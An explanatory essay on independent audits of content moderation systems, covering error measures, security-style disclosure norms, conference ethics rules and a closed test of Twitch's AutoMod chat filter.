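# Auditing content moderation systems: research norms, telling platforms before publication, and the risk of helping abusers

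## Moderation systems, independent audits and the idea of disclosure

Content moderation is deciding which posts, chat messages, videos and advertisements may stay on an online platform. A moderation system consists of the written rules, the software that applies them, and the people who check or overrule the software. In 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, urged companies to treat their pandemic-era reliance on automated moderation as temporary. In July 2026, it described automated moderation as a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech.

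Platforms publish counts of what they remove, but these counts show little about what the software missed or wrongly removed. Independent researchers therefore run their own tests and publish the results. When they find a fault, they face two questions that computer security researchers have worked on for decades: whether to tell the platform before the public, and how long to give it to fix the fault. Moderation complicates these questions because the employees who would have to respond are often busy protecting users from current abuse, and some of the people the filter is meant to stop may read the published results.

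### One message, from upload to appeal

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes how platforms usually check new posts. It draws on discussions with six services, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble. Software compares each upload with databases of known banned material, which may hold digital fingerprints of the files instead of copies, and blocks any match. This catches re-uploads of known illegal images, but a newly written threat in a public group matches nothing, so it normally appears on the site within seconds.

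A classifier, a program trained on examples that people labelled, then scores how likely the message is to break a particular rule. If the score passes a threshold set by the platform, the software may remove the message at once. A message with a lower but still suspicious score joins a queue for human review and may stay visible in the meantime, perhaps further down people's feeds. Users can also send a message to the queue by reporting it. The order of these steps varies, and some services run the classifier before any message appears.

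Moderation queues are long, so platforms rank the items in them. Ofcom gives the example of choosing whether a moderator first sees an item that is very probably vicious but reaches 100 people an hour, or a milder, less certain one that reaches 10,000. The moderator then removes the item or leaves it up. An author whose post is removed can usually appeal, and on some services a person who reported a post can also appeal against a decision to keep it.

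Moderators never see most posts, so a threatening post stays up if neither the classifier nor a user flags it. YouTube stated that automated flagging first detected 93.7% of the videos it removed in early 2023. That figure counts only removed videos, so it does not measure how many violating videos the software missed.

### Two kinds of error

Under-moderation means leaving up content that breaks the rules (a false negative). Over-moderation means blocking content that the rules allow (a false positive). The corresponding measures are recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches, and the true negative rate, the share of permitted items that it leaves alone.

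Take an invented chat of 1,000 messages, of which 100 break the rules, and a classifier that scores each message from 0 to 1.

| | Block at 0.8 or above | Block at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking messages blocked (of 100) | 60 | 85 |
| Rule-breaking messages missed | 40 | 15 |
| Permitted messages blocked (of 900) | 18 | 90 |
| Permitted messages left alone | 882 | 810 |
| Recall | 60% | 85% |
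| True negative rate | 98% | 90% |

The lower threshold blocks 25 more abusive messages and 72 more innocent ones. This happens because the scores of the two groups overlap. For example, a message in which a victim quotes an insult to complain about it may score higher than a veiled threat. A better classifier reduces the overlap and can improve both measures, while moving the threshold can only exchange one error for the other. At the extreme, a filter that blocked every message would have perfect recall but would also block every innocent message.

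Precision, the share of blocked messages that deserved blocking, also depends on how common abuse is. If only 1 message in 100 broke the rules, then among 10,000 messages the lower threshold would catch 85 abusive ones and block 990 innocent ones, nearly twelve for each abusive one caught. Recall and the true negative rate would not change. A researcher's test set may be half abuse, a much higher share than in real chat, so precision measured on the test does not carry over to the platform. Recall and the true negative rate do carry over, provided that the test messages resemble the real ones.

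### What an audit is

An algorithmic audit is a systematic test of an automated system already in use. The auditors who matter for disclosure are those independent of the system's owner. But Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that the term has come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

The method comes more from field experiments on discrimination than from accounting. Vecchione and colleagues trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to measure racial discrimination. No law yet prohibited that discrimination, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, and some met the organisations they had tested to discuss the findings. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person tests of how sellers and landlords treated Black home-seekers. Later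 researchers used written applications instead. In the best-known case, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with invented résumés, four to an employer, and applicants employers would take to be Black received markedly fewer callbacks.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed using this method on internet platforms. They acknowledged that the people tested do not know about it, lose time to applicants who do not exist, and may be shown to have broken the law. They wrote that scholars accept this because the evidence matters enough to society to justify doing without consent, and that a trivial question would not justify it. They described a Columbia business professor who in 2001 sent New York restaurants a false complaint of food poisoning to study customer service. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

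The move to auditing platforms also changed whom the results affect. Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, with little interest in any one of them. An algorithm audit usually examines a particular platform and names its owner. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 test of commercial face-analysis software, named three companies. Civic groups in the 1950s could ignore the question of whether to speak to the subject beforehand, but it is much harder to avoid when the subject is a named firm that could change its system next week.

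Outside auditors usually have only black-box access to a moderation system, meaning they can send inputs and observe outputs but cannot see the model, its training data or its code. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025), which tested the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch, describes this access as typical of such work. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) concludes that black-box methods are the only ones available in most cases, and that each has drawbacks. Scraping, the automatic collection of what a site displays, records the content but not how the system responds to a user. Using a programming interface provided by the platform takes less work, but the researcher then depends on the platform for the breadth and quality of the data. Test accounts, often called sock puppets, allow controlled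 comparisons, but they only imitate real users and the platform may block them. Data shared by volunteers reflects real users' experience, but makes it difficult to work out what caused what. Several of these methods may also breach a site's terms of service.

Résumé tests are also limited because they usually stop at the invitation to interview. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 hiring audits in which only 13 followed applicants to a job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback. A classifier test similarly covers only the filter's decision and misses what reviewers, user reports and appeals would have done afterwards, so a filter's recall of 60% does not mean that users end up seeing 40% of the abuse.

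### Disclosure in computer security

Security researchers have a routine for reporting vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, guidance from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides it into steps. A researcher who discovers a vulnerability reports it to the vendor, or to a third-party coordinator if necessary. The vendor checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against other work. It then develops and tests a fix, ideally a software patch, and the researcher can confirm that the fix works. The vulnerability and its fix are then published, and the organisations that run the software install the fix.

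Security researchers usually give a software vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, uses this deadline in its *90+30 policy*. If the vendor releases a patch in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. A flaw patched on day 47 therefore becomes public on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes the details then, unless the vendor is nearly ready, in which case it can get up to 14 more days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

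Project Zero (2019) bases its case for a deadline on experience. For over a decade, its researchers let vendors decide when a flaw became public, and many fixes took more than six months, while some never came. Such delays are harmful because attackers regularly find the same flaws. By July 2025, according to the team's own count, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws under deadline. A lone academic without Google's name might not get such a response. The team also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline, so a deadline works partly by changing the order in which vendors handle reports.

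Project Zero uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for the older arrangement in which the vendor sets the date. More broadly, coordinated disclosure means notifying the owner in advance, allowing an agreed or announced period for a fix, and then publishing. Governments support the general practice. In July 2026, American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies issued CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

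The security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that the 90-day window rests on assumptions that no longer hold, including that whoever finds a bug is probably the only one to have spotted it, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Project Zero still uses the window. Its *Reporting Transparency* lists flaws that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

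### Why a moderation failure is not quite a bug

Much of this routine also works for moderation, but a moderation failure is a different kind of problem from those the routine was designed for.

A vendor can usually reproduce a software vulnerability by following a set of steps. By contrast, every classifier of human language gets some messages wrong, so one missed insult proves almost nothing. An auditor instead measures an error rate, which is specific to the messages, settings and month tested. To validate that rate, the platform needs the auditor's test messages and labels, and it may reasonably question both.

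Repair is also less definite in moderation than in software security, where a patch closes the hole. A platform can retrain its classifier or lower the threshold, but a lower threshold causes more errors against people who broke no rule. For some offences, such as harassment, Ofcom notes that the right answer depends on context and nuance, which classifiers handle badly. There may be no date on which the failure is fixed, so a 90-day disclosure period needs some other event to end it, such as an agreed improvement in recall without a fall in the true negative rate. Deployment is simpler in moderation, because a platform that runs its own filter can change it for everyone at once. The 30 days allowed for installing a software patch therefore have no obvious counterpart.

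Auditors and platforms may also disagree about what counts as an error. Project Zero finds that it rarely disagrees with software developers about how serious a flaw is. Disagreement about speech is normal, because users differ in what they find harmful and platforms write different rules. People can also dispute the settings used in a test. When the American Civil Liberties Union showed that Amazon's face-recognition product had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs, Amazon objected that the testers should have used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public-safety work. Vecchione and colleagues relate that the testers replied that they had used the product's default of 80%. Both sides could accept the count of 28 and still disagree about whether the product had failed.

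Finally, the platform may already know what an audit would tell it. A company that sets a threshold has to decide how many errors of each kind to accept, and it can measure them with data that no outsider has. York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that the documents the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta included a statistic on mistakes by the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content. If a platform knows its error rate and has decided to accept it, it learns nothing from advance notice, and publication mainly affects everyone else. When a vendor declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes it straight away and treats it as an ordinary bug. Under the same rule, auditors would publish many moderation findings on the day the platform replied, even though the gaps in its filter could still harm the people it was supposed to protect.

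Finding somebody to tell is also a practical obstacle. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 systems for reporting faults in general-purpose AI, a neighbouring field. They define a "flaw" as any condition that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy, which is broader than a vulnerability and would fit a moderation failure well. The reporting channels are narrower. For instance, Google's vulnerability programme for AI sends content violations elsewhere, and even experienced researchers struggled to work out where a report belonged.

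### Whose interests conflict

Ordinary users want a service they can use, and some idea of how well it protects them. Targets of abuse benefit most from higher recall, but they are also harmed most if a published gap attracts attackers before the platform closes it. People whose posts the software wrongly blocks want a higher true negative rate. EFF says this group includes people who document human-rights abuses, whose footage can resemble the extremist material that filters look for. It also reports persistent inequities for speakers of languages with little training data. The same person can belong to both groups, as when a gay user receives harassment that the filter misses and then has a post describing it removed.

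Trust-and-safety teams, the staff who write, build and enforce a platform's protections, have limited time. An auditor's report joins a queue that is already longer than reviewers can read, and someone must check the report before the team knows whether it deserves attention. These teams are also distinct from the company that employs them, and may agree with an audit but lack the budget to act on it. Automation matters to reviewers because it can spare them some of the material that damages their mental health.

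Auditors want to publish findings that other researchers can check, and many also want the company they audit to improve. York and McSherry argue that companies should automate removals only where they are sufficiently confident that the process is accurate, and outside measurement is one of the few ways to test that confidence. But to check a measurement, researchers need details of the messages, settings and results. Abusers want those details too, and an auditor who omits them for that reason also withholds them from researchers who might have found a mistake in the audit.

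## What codes of conduct and published ethics statements ask of auditors

Academics who audit moderation systems have to satisfy an ethics committee and a conference's reviewers, while journalists answer to an editor and a campaign group may have only its own handbook. *Our First Year* (2021), a newsletter by the editor of the US technology newsroom The Markup, described a field with no agreed standards for independent audits. The codes that do exist rarely require auditors to tell the platform what they found before they publish it.

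### Conference rules

Security conferences tightened their ethics rules after an experiment on Linux, the open-source operating system. In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code changes to the maintainers of its core to test whether reviewers would catch the flaws. They neither told the maintainers nor obtained proper approval first. In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) compare this with a 2024 experiment in which University of Zurich researchers used AI-written comments to argue with members of a Reddit debating forum while posing as invented people, including rape survivors. They conclude that studies that expose people or systems to something harmful have no standard ethical framework across disciplines.

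Both scandals were about what researchers owe people before a test. Advance notice to a platform comes after the test and before publication. An auditor can have good reasons not to tell the platform about a test while it is running, since a company that knows which account belongs to the tester can treat it differently. The auditor can still tell the company everything the day after the test.

Security researchers most often consult the Menlo Report on such questions. The US Department of Homeland Security published it in 2012 to adapt the ethics of human-subject research to computing, and USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, recommended it to authors in its 2025 guidelines. The report has four principles. Respect for persons covers consent and the interests of bystanders whom the research affects. Beneficence means keeping harm low and benefit high. Justice concerns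 who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it. Respect for law and public interest covers legality and openness about methods and results.

None of the four is a duty to tell a company first. Beneficence supports notice when a platform could close a gap before abusers learn of it. Beneficence and the commitment to openness both support quick publication when users who knew about the gap could protect themselves, for instance by choosing a stricter setting. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) cites disclosure as an example of a trade-off that may have no clear resolution.

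USENIX has changed its rules almost every year. For 2025, authors had to consider ethics but could depart from the guidelines. For 2026, USENIX required an appendix with a "stakeholder-based" analysis, or a justification for using another approach. *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2* (Li, 2026) explains to students that authors had to consider everyone the work might affect, including companies, and to cover the effects of both the experiment and its publication. Authors therefore had to consider how publication would affect a platform even if they had not contacted it.

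The USENIX call for papers for August 2027 makes the ethics appendix optional, though "strongly encouraged". Reviewers can still ask for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds. The call does not require advance notice, but it allows time for it. Authors may report vulnerabilities to vendors while their paper is under anonymous review, and they may ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the conference opens. A paper from the first submission round, due in final form on 14 January, could stay unpublished until 11 August, which is more than twice as long as Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline.

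USENIX still requires an appendix on open science. Authors must release the data and code behind a paper or explain why they cannot, and USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as an explanation. An auditor could therefore withhold the messages that a filter missed from the public release and show them to reviewers in confidence. Under the 2027 rules, auditors must justify withholding test messages, but they have to justify not telling the platform only if a reviewer asks.

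Other security venues differ mostly in emphasis. For *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, Koch, Hartung and colleagues (2026) read the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026 and found that most had no specific disclosure requirement. NDSS comes close, stating that authors who report a potentially high-impact vulnerability should discuss their disclosure plan. In 2026, ACM CCS began requiring an ethics section in papers that raise ethical concerns, and it lists disclosure as one way to reduce harm. PETS, a leading privacy conference, does not mention disclosure. Even the NDSS rule would cover a moderation failure only if reviewers considered it a vulnerability.

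Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* is closer to the moderation auditor's situation because it is written for social scientists, journalists, civil society groups and affected communities who test a system without its owner's cooperation. None of its nine steps, which run from choosing a system to making recommendations, is to tell the company before publication. The last step includes practical remedies for the developers, but an auditor could send these privately or publish them in the report. Eticas wants audits to prompt developers to fix faults, as coordinated disclosure does, but its steps set no period for the fix.

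### What a right of reply is for

Journalists have their own convention, the right of reply, under which they ask the subject of a critical story for comment before publishing. The Markup's ethics policy commits its reporters to "a significant effort to obtain a response" and to telling readers what efforts they made.

Nieman Lab's *Big tech is watching you. Who's watching big tech?* (2020) reports that The Markup also planned to let companies and agencies challenge its findings before publication by giving them the data it had collected on them and the code it had used. Its editor, Julia Angwin, reasoned that nobody has a stronger incentive to find the mistakes. For its first investigation, of an algorithm Allstate used to adjust car insurance prices, The Markup sent the insurer its statistical analysis and code in November 2019 and published in late February 2020. Allstate declined to answer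 the detailed questions and raised no specific problem with the statistics.

Allstate had about three months to find errors in the story, not to change its prices. Project Zero gives software vendors roughly as long to fix a bug. Allstate found no errors, and the reporters could tell their readers so.

Coordinated disclosure is meant to get a flaw fixed, so the auditor waits to publish until the platform fixes it or a deadline passes. A right of reply is meant to make the report accurate and fair, so the auditor waits until the platform has had a reasonable chance to answer. The platform also needs different material for each. To check an auditor's recall figure, it needs the whole test set, including the messages the filter handled correctly. To improve the filter, its engineers mainly need the misses and some idea of what they have in common.

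A right of reply can bring out disputes early, such as Amazon's complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union had tested its face-recognition product at the wrong threshold. The testers could have run the software at both thresholds and published both results.

The Markup's interviewing rules are better suited to getting a company's public reply than to helping it fix a problem. When people speak for a company, The Markup accepts only on-the-record statements and attributes each to a named person. An engineer representing the company could not explain in confidence why a filter fails on certain messages, although a useful conversation about a fix would often involve that. A request for comment a week before publication may also give the company a fair chance to reply but no time to change anything.

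### What recent audits disclosed and withheld

Ethics statements show how researchers use this freedom. Four from 2026 concern platforms, though only one comes from a study that is strictly an audit of moderation.

For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 test accounts for up to 16 days to see whether TikTok's recommendations drew users towards particular topics and opinions. In four workshops with ethics and legal experts, they identified 36 risks of algorithmic auditing. They rated each by exposure, likelihood and severity and looked for countermeasures. Their ethics statement discusses the most important risks: handling personal data, breaking TikTok's terms of service (which they consider lawful for this kind of research in the EU), inflating view and like counts, and labelling errors by the language model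 that steered the accounts. These risks come mostly from running the test. The statement does not mention giving TikTok the results.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the code that X has published for its recommendation system, without creating any accounts. They found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, list or setting missing from the release. Their main ethical worry was dual use, since describing how X treats verified accounts or safety labels could help people game the system. They therefore described mechanisms only as far as accountability required, gave no advice on optimising posts, and discussed only what X had already released about its system.

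The last of these safeguards is weaker than it looks, because a guide to which parts of the code matter is useful to a manipulator even if all of it was already public. The release runs to about 615,000 lines, and Bekavac and Mayer consider reading it from the bottom up unrealistic. Their statement does not mention contacting X either. A right of reply would have been more useful here than a period for repair, because X already knew its own code but could have corrected mistakes. Bekavac and Mayer list misattribution as their second risk, since a release may contain code that no longer runs, and X's engineers know which code does.

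Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, studied a platform that publishes its moderation decisions as a public stream. They collected 10.6 million labels applied to posts in 2025. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the moderation service had caught only 22% of those the researchers judged harmful. In their ethics section, they justify the study as observational, since they used public data, contacted no users, ran no automated accounts and reported aggregate results.

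These are good grounds for believing that the study harmed nobody while it was under way, but they do not settle whether its findings could help abusers afterwards. The paper also examines why automated checks miss some harmful images, including the scores at which the checks act. Bluesky had published a version of those rules in 2024, which reduces the concern, but the ethics section does not discuss it or mention telling Bluesky. ICWSM, a conference on social media research, accepted the paper for 2027, so its reviewers evidently did not insist on a statement about whether Bluesky was told.

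In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped 3,755 accounts on three Chinese content platforms that publish paid promotion for AI assistants to find and repeat. To identify the first accounts, they bought two articles about a fictitious company. They plan to release their tools and data but withhold the key linking pseudonyms to real accounts, because they inferred the coordination between accounts and did not observe it directly. They gave no advance notice, reasoning that they had found "a manipulation pattern rather than a software vulnerability".

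Koch and colleagues describe a 2025 privacy study in which Kancherla and colleagues measured whether websites let visitors withdraw their consent to tracking. Kancherla's team notified the 23 companies whose domains they named in the main text, but apparently no others. They drew on earlier evidence that website owners fix more problems when a notification mentions fines and comes from a legal academic.

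| Study | Whom the researchers told | What they withheld | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok recommendations (Pecher and colleagues) | No notification mentioned | Creators' names; anonymised data available only on request | Protection of personal data |
| X's published code (Bekavac and Mayer) | No notification mentioned | Advice on optimising posts | Readers could game the system |
| Bluesky's moderation labels (Singh and colleagues) | No notification mentioned | Results for individual posts | Keeping risk low |
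| Paid promotion aimed at AI assistants (Tang and colleagues) | No notification mentioned; they held that vulnerability disclosure did not apply | The key from pseudonyms to accounts | A manipulation pattern is no software vulnerability; the key would single out operators on inferred evidence |
| Withdrawal of consent (Kancherla and colleagues, as described by Koch and colleagues) | The 23 companies named in the main text | Apparently the names of other companies | Notifications of this kind had led to more repairs |

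### How often researchers report telling anyone

These five examples show that practice varies, but not how common each practice is. A different five could make giving platforms notice look routine. The closest thing to a systematic count, by Koch and colleagues, covers security and privacy papers, not moderation audits. They searched the ten conferences' papers since 2018 for studies that looked for security vulnerabilities or breaches of privacy law. They found 19 privacy papers and a much larger set of security papers, from which they randomly drew 23, spread across years and types of disclosure policy.

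| | Security papers (23) | Privacy papers (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Told every responsible party | 16 (70%) | 4 (21%) |
| Told some of them | 1 | 3 |
| Reported telling nobody | 6 | 12 |

Two of the six security papers in the last row gave a reason. In one case, newer versions of the software had already fixed every flaw, and in the other, the owners were anonymous blockchain users.

The samples are small, and some researchers may have notified a company without mentioning it, although Koch and colleagues think this unlikely. Their search for privacy papers also required the name of a privacy law, so it favoured studies of legal compliance. Still, the gap is wide given that the two groups publish at many of the same conferences, and the written rules do not explain it. Most calls for papers have no specific disclosure requirement, but security researchers usually report disclosure anyway. Disclosure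 is a professional habit among them that privacy researchers have not adopted to the same degree.

Moderation audits could fit either category. A gap in a filter is like a security hole because hostile people can exploit it, but it is also like a privacy violation because the company may have chosen the behaviour that the researchers object to.

### When the finding is not a software flaw

Tang and colleagues are right that the accounts they found do not exploit a software flaw and that no patch would end paid promotion. But this alone cannot excuse auditors from giving notice, because the same is true of nearly every moderation failure, and people who audit filters would then almost never owe notice to anyone.

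A better test is whether the platform could reduce the harm if told before publication. Tang and colleagues evidently think platforms can do something, since they recommend screening for accounts that promote several unrelated clients or copy one another's titles, and call the operators of platforms and assistants "best placed to act". A platform that followed this advice would want the list of accounts. The researchers have good reason to keep the list out of the public dataset, but that reason does not rule out sharing it with the platforms in confidence.

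It also matters whether a platform hears of the findings before publication. In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast in China exposed a service of this kind. Afterwards, the accounts in the network published fewer articles with ranking titles and more in other formats. Tang and colleagues found that the accounts were still coordinated, so the network could still be detected. But the change suggests that the operators respond to publicity, and a platform that first hears of the findings on publication day has no time to act before the operators can respond.

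Sharing the list would also have put ordinary account holders at risk. When the researchers checked a sample from one platform, 5 of the 65 accounts that their rule had assigned to the network turned out to be ordinary. If that rate held for all 3,755 accounts, nearly 290 account holders could face sanctions because of a mistaken inference. That is a reason to send the evidence with the names and to ask the platform to check each case before it acts.

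Abusers seldom gain much from learning that a filter blocks innocent posts, so an auditor who has found only over-moderation has little safety reason to delay publication. Contacting the platform first can still help correct errors in the audit's figures, and an early fix may benefit people whose posts are wrongly blocked.

### Notice and independence

Other objections concern the researcher's role. Koch and colleagues argue that privacy researchers may help a company avoid a fine if they report a violation to it, or help to impose one if they report it to the authorities. A general duty to notify could push researchers into activism or enforcement against their own convictions. Some papers in Koch and colleagues' sample show how much researchers already differ on this. One team told app developers about its findings but deliberately did not tell the authorities, to spare the developers financial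 harm.

Koch and colleagues also fear that companies may take less care over privacy if they can count on academics to warn them, and that reviewers may start to reward successful reports more than original research. They have not measured either effect.

Some of this applies to moderation. A large platform that receives a free, carefully labelled test of its filter saves money it could have spent on testing. An auditor who depends on a company's goodwill for replies may also find it harder to publish a harsh result. But the doubt about whether anyone is harmed, which is central to the privacy case, is weaker here. Koch and colleagues point out that a breach of privacy law need not hurt anyone, whereas a threat that a filter misses usually has a recipient.

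The Markup has shown a company its findings early without giving it control over them. Its policy bars everyone outside the editorial process, including donors and board members, from reading a story before publication. It gave Allstate its data analysis and code, which Allstate could dispute, but not a draft. Academics can do the same if they name a publication date in their first message and keep to it.

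Warning a company before publication gives it time to prepare its public response, or to adjust the filter to handle the auditor's test messages without fixing the wider fault. Auditors can guard against such a narrow fix by withholding some of the test messages and running them after the company reports that the filter is fixed.

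## Controlled tests that no user sees: Twitch's AutoMod and commercial moderation services

To measure what a filter misses, an auditor has to send it hateful messages, and on most platforms other users would read every message that got through. A closed test avoids this by using a live platform but letting only the research team see the messages. Shukla and colleagues tested Twitch's chat filter this way in the winter of 2024–25. Auditors can also test the moderation software that technology companies offer to websites, without using a platform at all. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues did this with five commercial services in *Lost in Moderation* (2025).

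### Choosing a platform

Shukla and colleagues reviewed the 43 largest platforms that host users' content. They needed a space that outsiders could not see and wanted adjustable moderation tools, preferably ones built on machine learning. Testing a plain list of banned words would only have shown which words were on it.

Reddit and Twitch qualified, and the team also considered Discord. Reddit has private communities and Discord has private servers, but Reddit needed add-on software for machine-learned moderation, and Discord screened text by keyword. On Twitch, where viewers chat during live video broadcasts, the researchers could keep a stream to themselves by leaving off its tags. Twitch's filter, AutoMod, also gives a reason for each message it stops.

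Very few large platforms therefore allow a closed test of this kind, and those that do are not a random sample. The researchers chose Twitch partly because it gives streamers more control and more explanation than its rivals do. They call its work on AutoMod commendable, but their headline figures still reflect badly on Twitch, while platforms with cruder or less open tools went untested.

### How the test worked

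AutoMod screens the chat on an individual streamer's channel. The streamer sets its strictness from 0 to 4 for several kinds of content. AutoMod holds any message it flags in a queue, where the streamer or a moderator can release or reject it. The messages that the researchers counted as blocked were therefore usually ones that AutoMod had held, and on a real channel a person might have released them later. The researchers concentrated on the category for discrimination and slurs, which has separate filters for disability, for misogyny, for sexuality and gender, and for race, ethnicity and religion. They used the strictest setting for most of the tests.

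The researchers ran three bots at a time. One posted messages in the chat, and another read the chat as a viewer would and recorded everything that appeared. The third subscribed to PubSub, a Twitch feed that reports events to outside software, and recorded each message AutoMod held, along with the words that had triggered it and a label such as misogyny or racism. The posting bot kept to Twitch's speed limit for ordinary bots and averaged 0.43 messages a second.

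Some messages reached neither of the recording bots. When the researchers sent a few by hand, Twitch blocked them. Most contained particular slurs, so the team suspects that Twitch checks all chat against a list of banned words before it reaches AutoMod. This undocumented layer protects some groups more than others. On two of the datasets, it accounted for 37.4% of the anti-Black hate that Twitch caught, but only 6.1% of the anti-Jewish hate and 8.6% of the anti-Muslim hate.

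Twitch also kept banning the bots, so the researchers had to create at least 30 developer accounts to finish. They suspect that Twitch's anti-fraud measures caused the bans. Twitch had reason to distrust such accounts, because a bot that posts thousands of slurs to a channel with no audience looks much like one preparing for a "hate raid". Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven* describes these raids, in which anonymous users, many of them bots, flooded streamers' chats with abuse.

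The paper reports that the four datasets supplied over 107,000 comments, but that the researchers sent around 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. Evidently they ran many comments several times, for instance with one filter on and then with all of them. One set of bots would need about eight days without a break to send 300,000 messages. The 300,000 figure is the right measure of the load on Twitch, while the 107,000 figure better shows how much evidence supports the main results.

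### What AutoMod missed and what it held

| Dataset | Source of the comments | Recall | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts that people rated for offensiveness | 19% | 91% |
| DynaHate | Text that trained annotators wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers | 41% | 59% |
| ToxiGen | Statements about minority groups generated by the language model GPT-3 | 7% | 98% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Twitter posts from hate communities and their followers | 6% | 97% |
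| All four | | 22% | 84% |

At the overall rates, AutoMod would stop 220 of 1,000 hateful messages and 160 of 1,000 benign ones. The other 780 hateful messages and 840 benign ones would reach the chat.

If 100 of 10,000 messages in an ordinary Twitch chat were hateful, the same rates would mean 22 hateful messages caught and 1,584 harmless ones held, which few streamers would accept. Fewer harmless messages would probably be held in practice, because viewers mostly post greetings, jokes and remarks about the game, whereas the benign comments in a hate-speech dataset often mention minority groups or use crude language. DynaHate's are especially hard to classify because its writers were trying to fool classifiers. On the other three datasets, the true negative rate was between 91% and 98%.

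Recall depends just as heavily on the test set. With only the disability filter on, AutoMod caught 44.2% of the hate about disability in DynaHate and 2.9% of it in ToxiGen. An auditor could make AutoMod look good or bad by choosing the dataset, so the range across datasets is more informative than the 22%.

The labels are also open to dispute. For SBIC, the researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive. They put posts that divided the annotators in the benign group and counted it as an error when AutoMod stopped them. For ToxiGen, they selected statements using the type of prompt that had produced them and another classifier's score. AutoMod's 7% therefore partly reflects how much it disagrees with that classifier.

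The evidence about why AutoMod fails is stronger than the evidence about how often it fails. AutoMod caught only 6 to 7% of implicit hate, which uses stereotypes and insinuation instead of slurs, in the two datasets devoted to it. To test whether slurs determined AutoMod's decisions, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive SBIC posts that it had missed and replaced each group's ordinary name with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Nothing else in the posts had changed, so the slurs must have made the difference. This conclusion holds whether or not the posts resemble real chat.

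The same reliance on particular words leads to over-moderation. Twitch's rules allow people to use sensitive terms "in an empowering way" when the intent is clear. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases and had the language model GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them, some educational and some affectionate. AutoMod held 89.5% of these sentences at its medium setting and 98.5% at its strictest. In another example from the audit, it held "All LGBTQ people should live freely" but let through a message that called for separating transgender students from their classmates.

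This test was small, apparently about 200 sentences, and every sentence contained a phrase likely to set off a filter, so it does not show how often AutoMod holds what gay or disabled people actually write. It does show that making the filter stricter can be a poor trade-off. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, going from the medium to the strictest setting raised recall only from 6.31% to 6.42%. If a streamer made that change, AutoMod would catch almost no additional implicit hate, but it would hold most of the harmless sentences of this kind that it had been letting through.

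AutoMod did not take the surrounding messages into account either. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful posts when the researchers sent them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 benign ones. Changing the order made no difference. This helps with disclosure, because Twitch's engineers could send the same messages to an unchanged filter and expect the same results.

The researchers gave Twitch's guidelines to seven language models available at the time and asked them to judge a sample of 10,000 comments, half of them hateful. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful comments, while AutoMod caught 24%. However, the models did not have to work at the speed of live chat, and the comparison leaves out the cost of running them on every message.

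Simple alterations to the text of a message were also enough to defeat the filter in most cases.

### The ethics statement

According to the paper's ethics statement, nobody outside the research team saw the hateful messages. The design supports this, since the only other reader in the chat was a bot. The one possible exception is a Twitch employee reviewing the banned accounts, and the team could not know whether this happened. The researchers had agreed to work with the material, which came from public datasets.

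The researchers acknowledge that they broke Twitch's terms of service by posting hate speech, and cite the US case Sandvig v. Barr in their defence. They do not separately defend opening new accounts after the bans. A ban by an automatic fraud check does not mean that Twitch considered the research and refused it, but it would have been a natural point to ask Twitch for permission to continue. However, asking would have revealed which accounts to treat differently, and the statement could have explained how the team weighed that risk against the reasons for asking.

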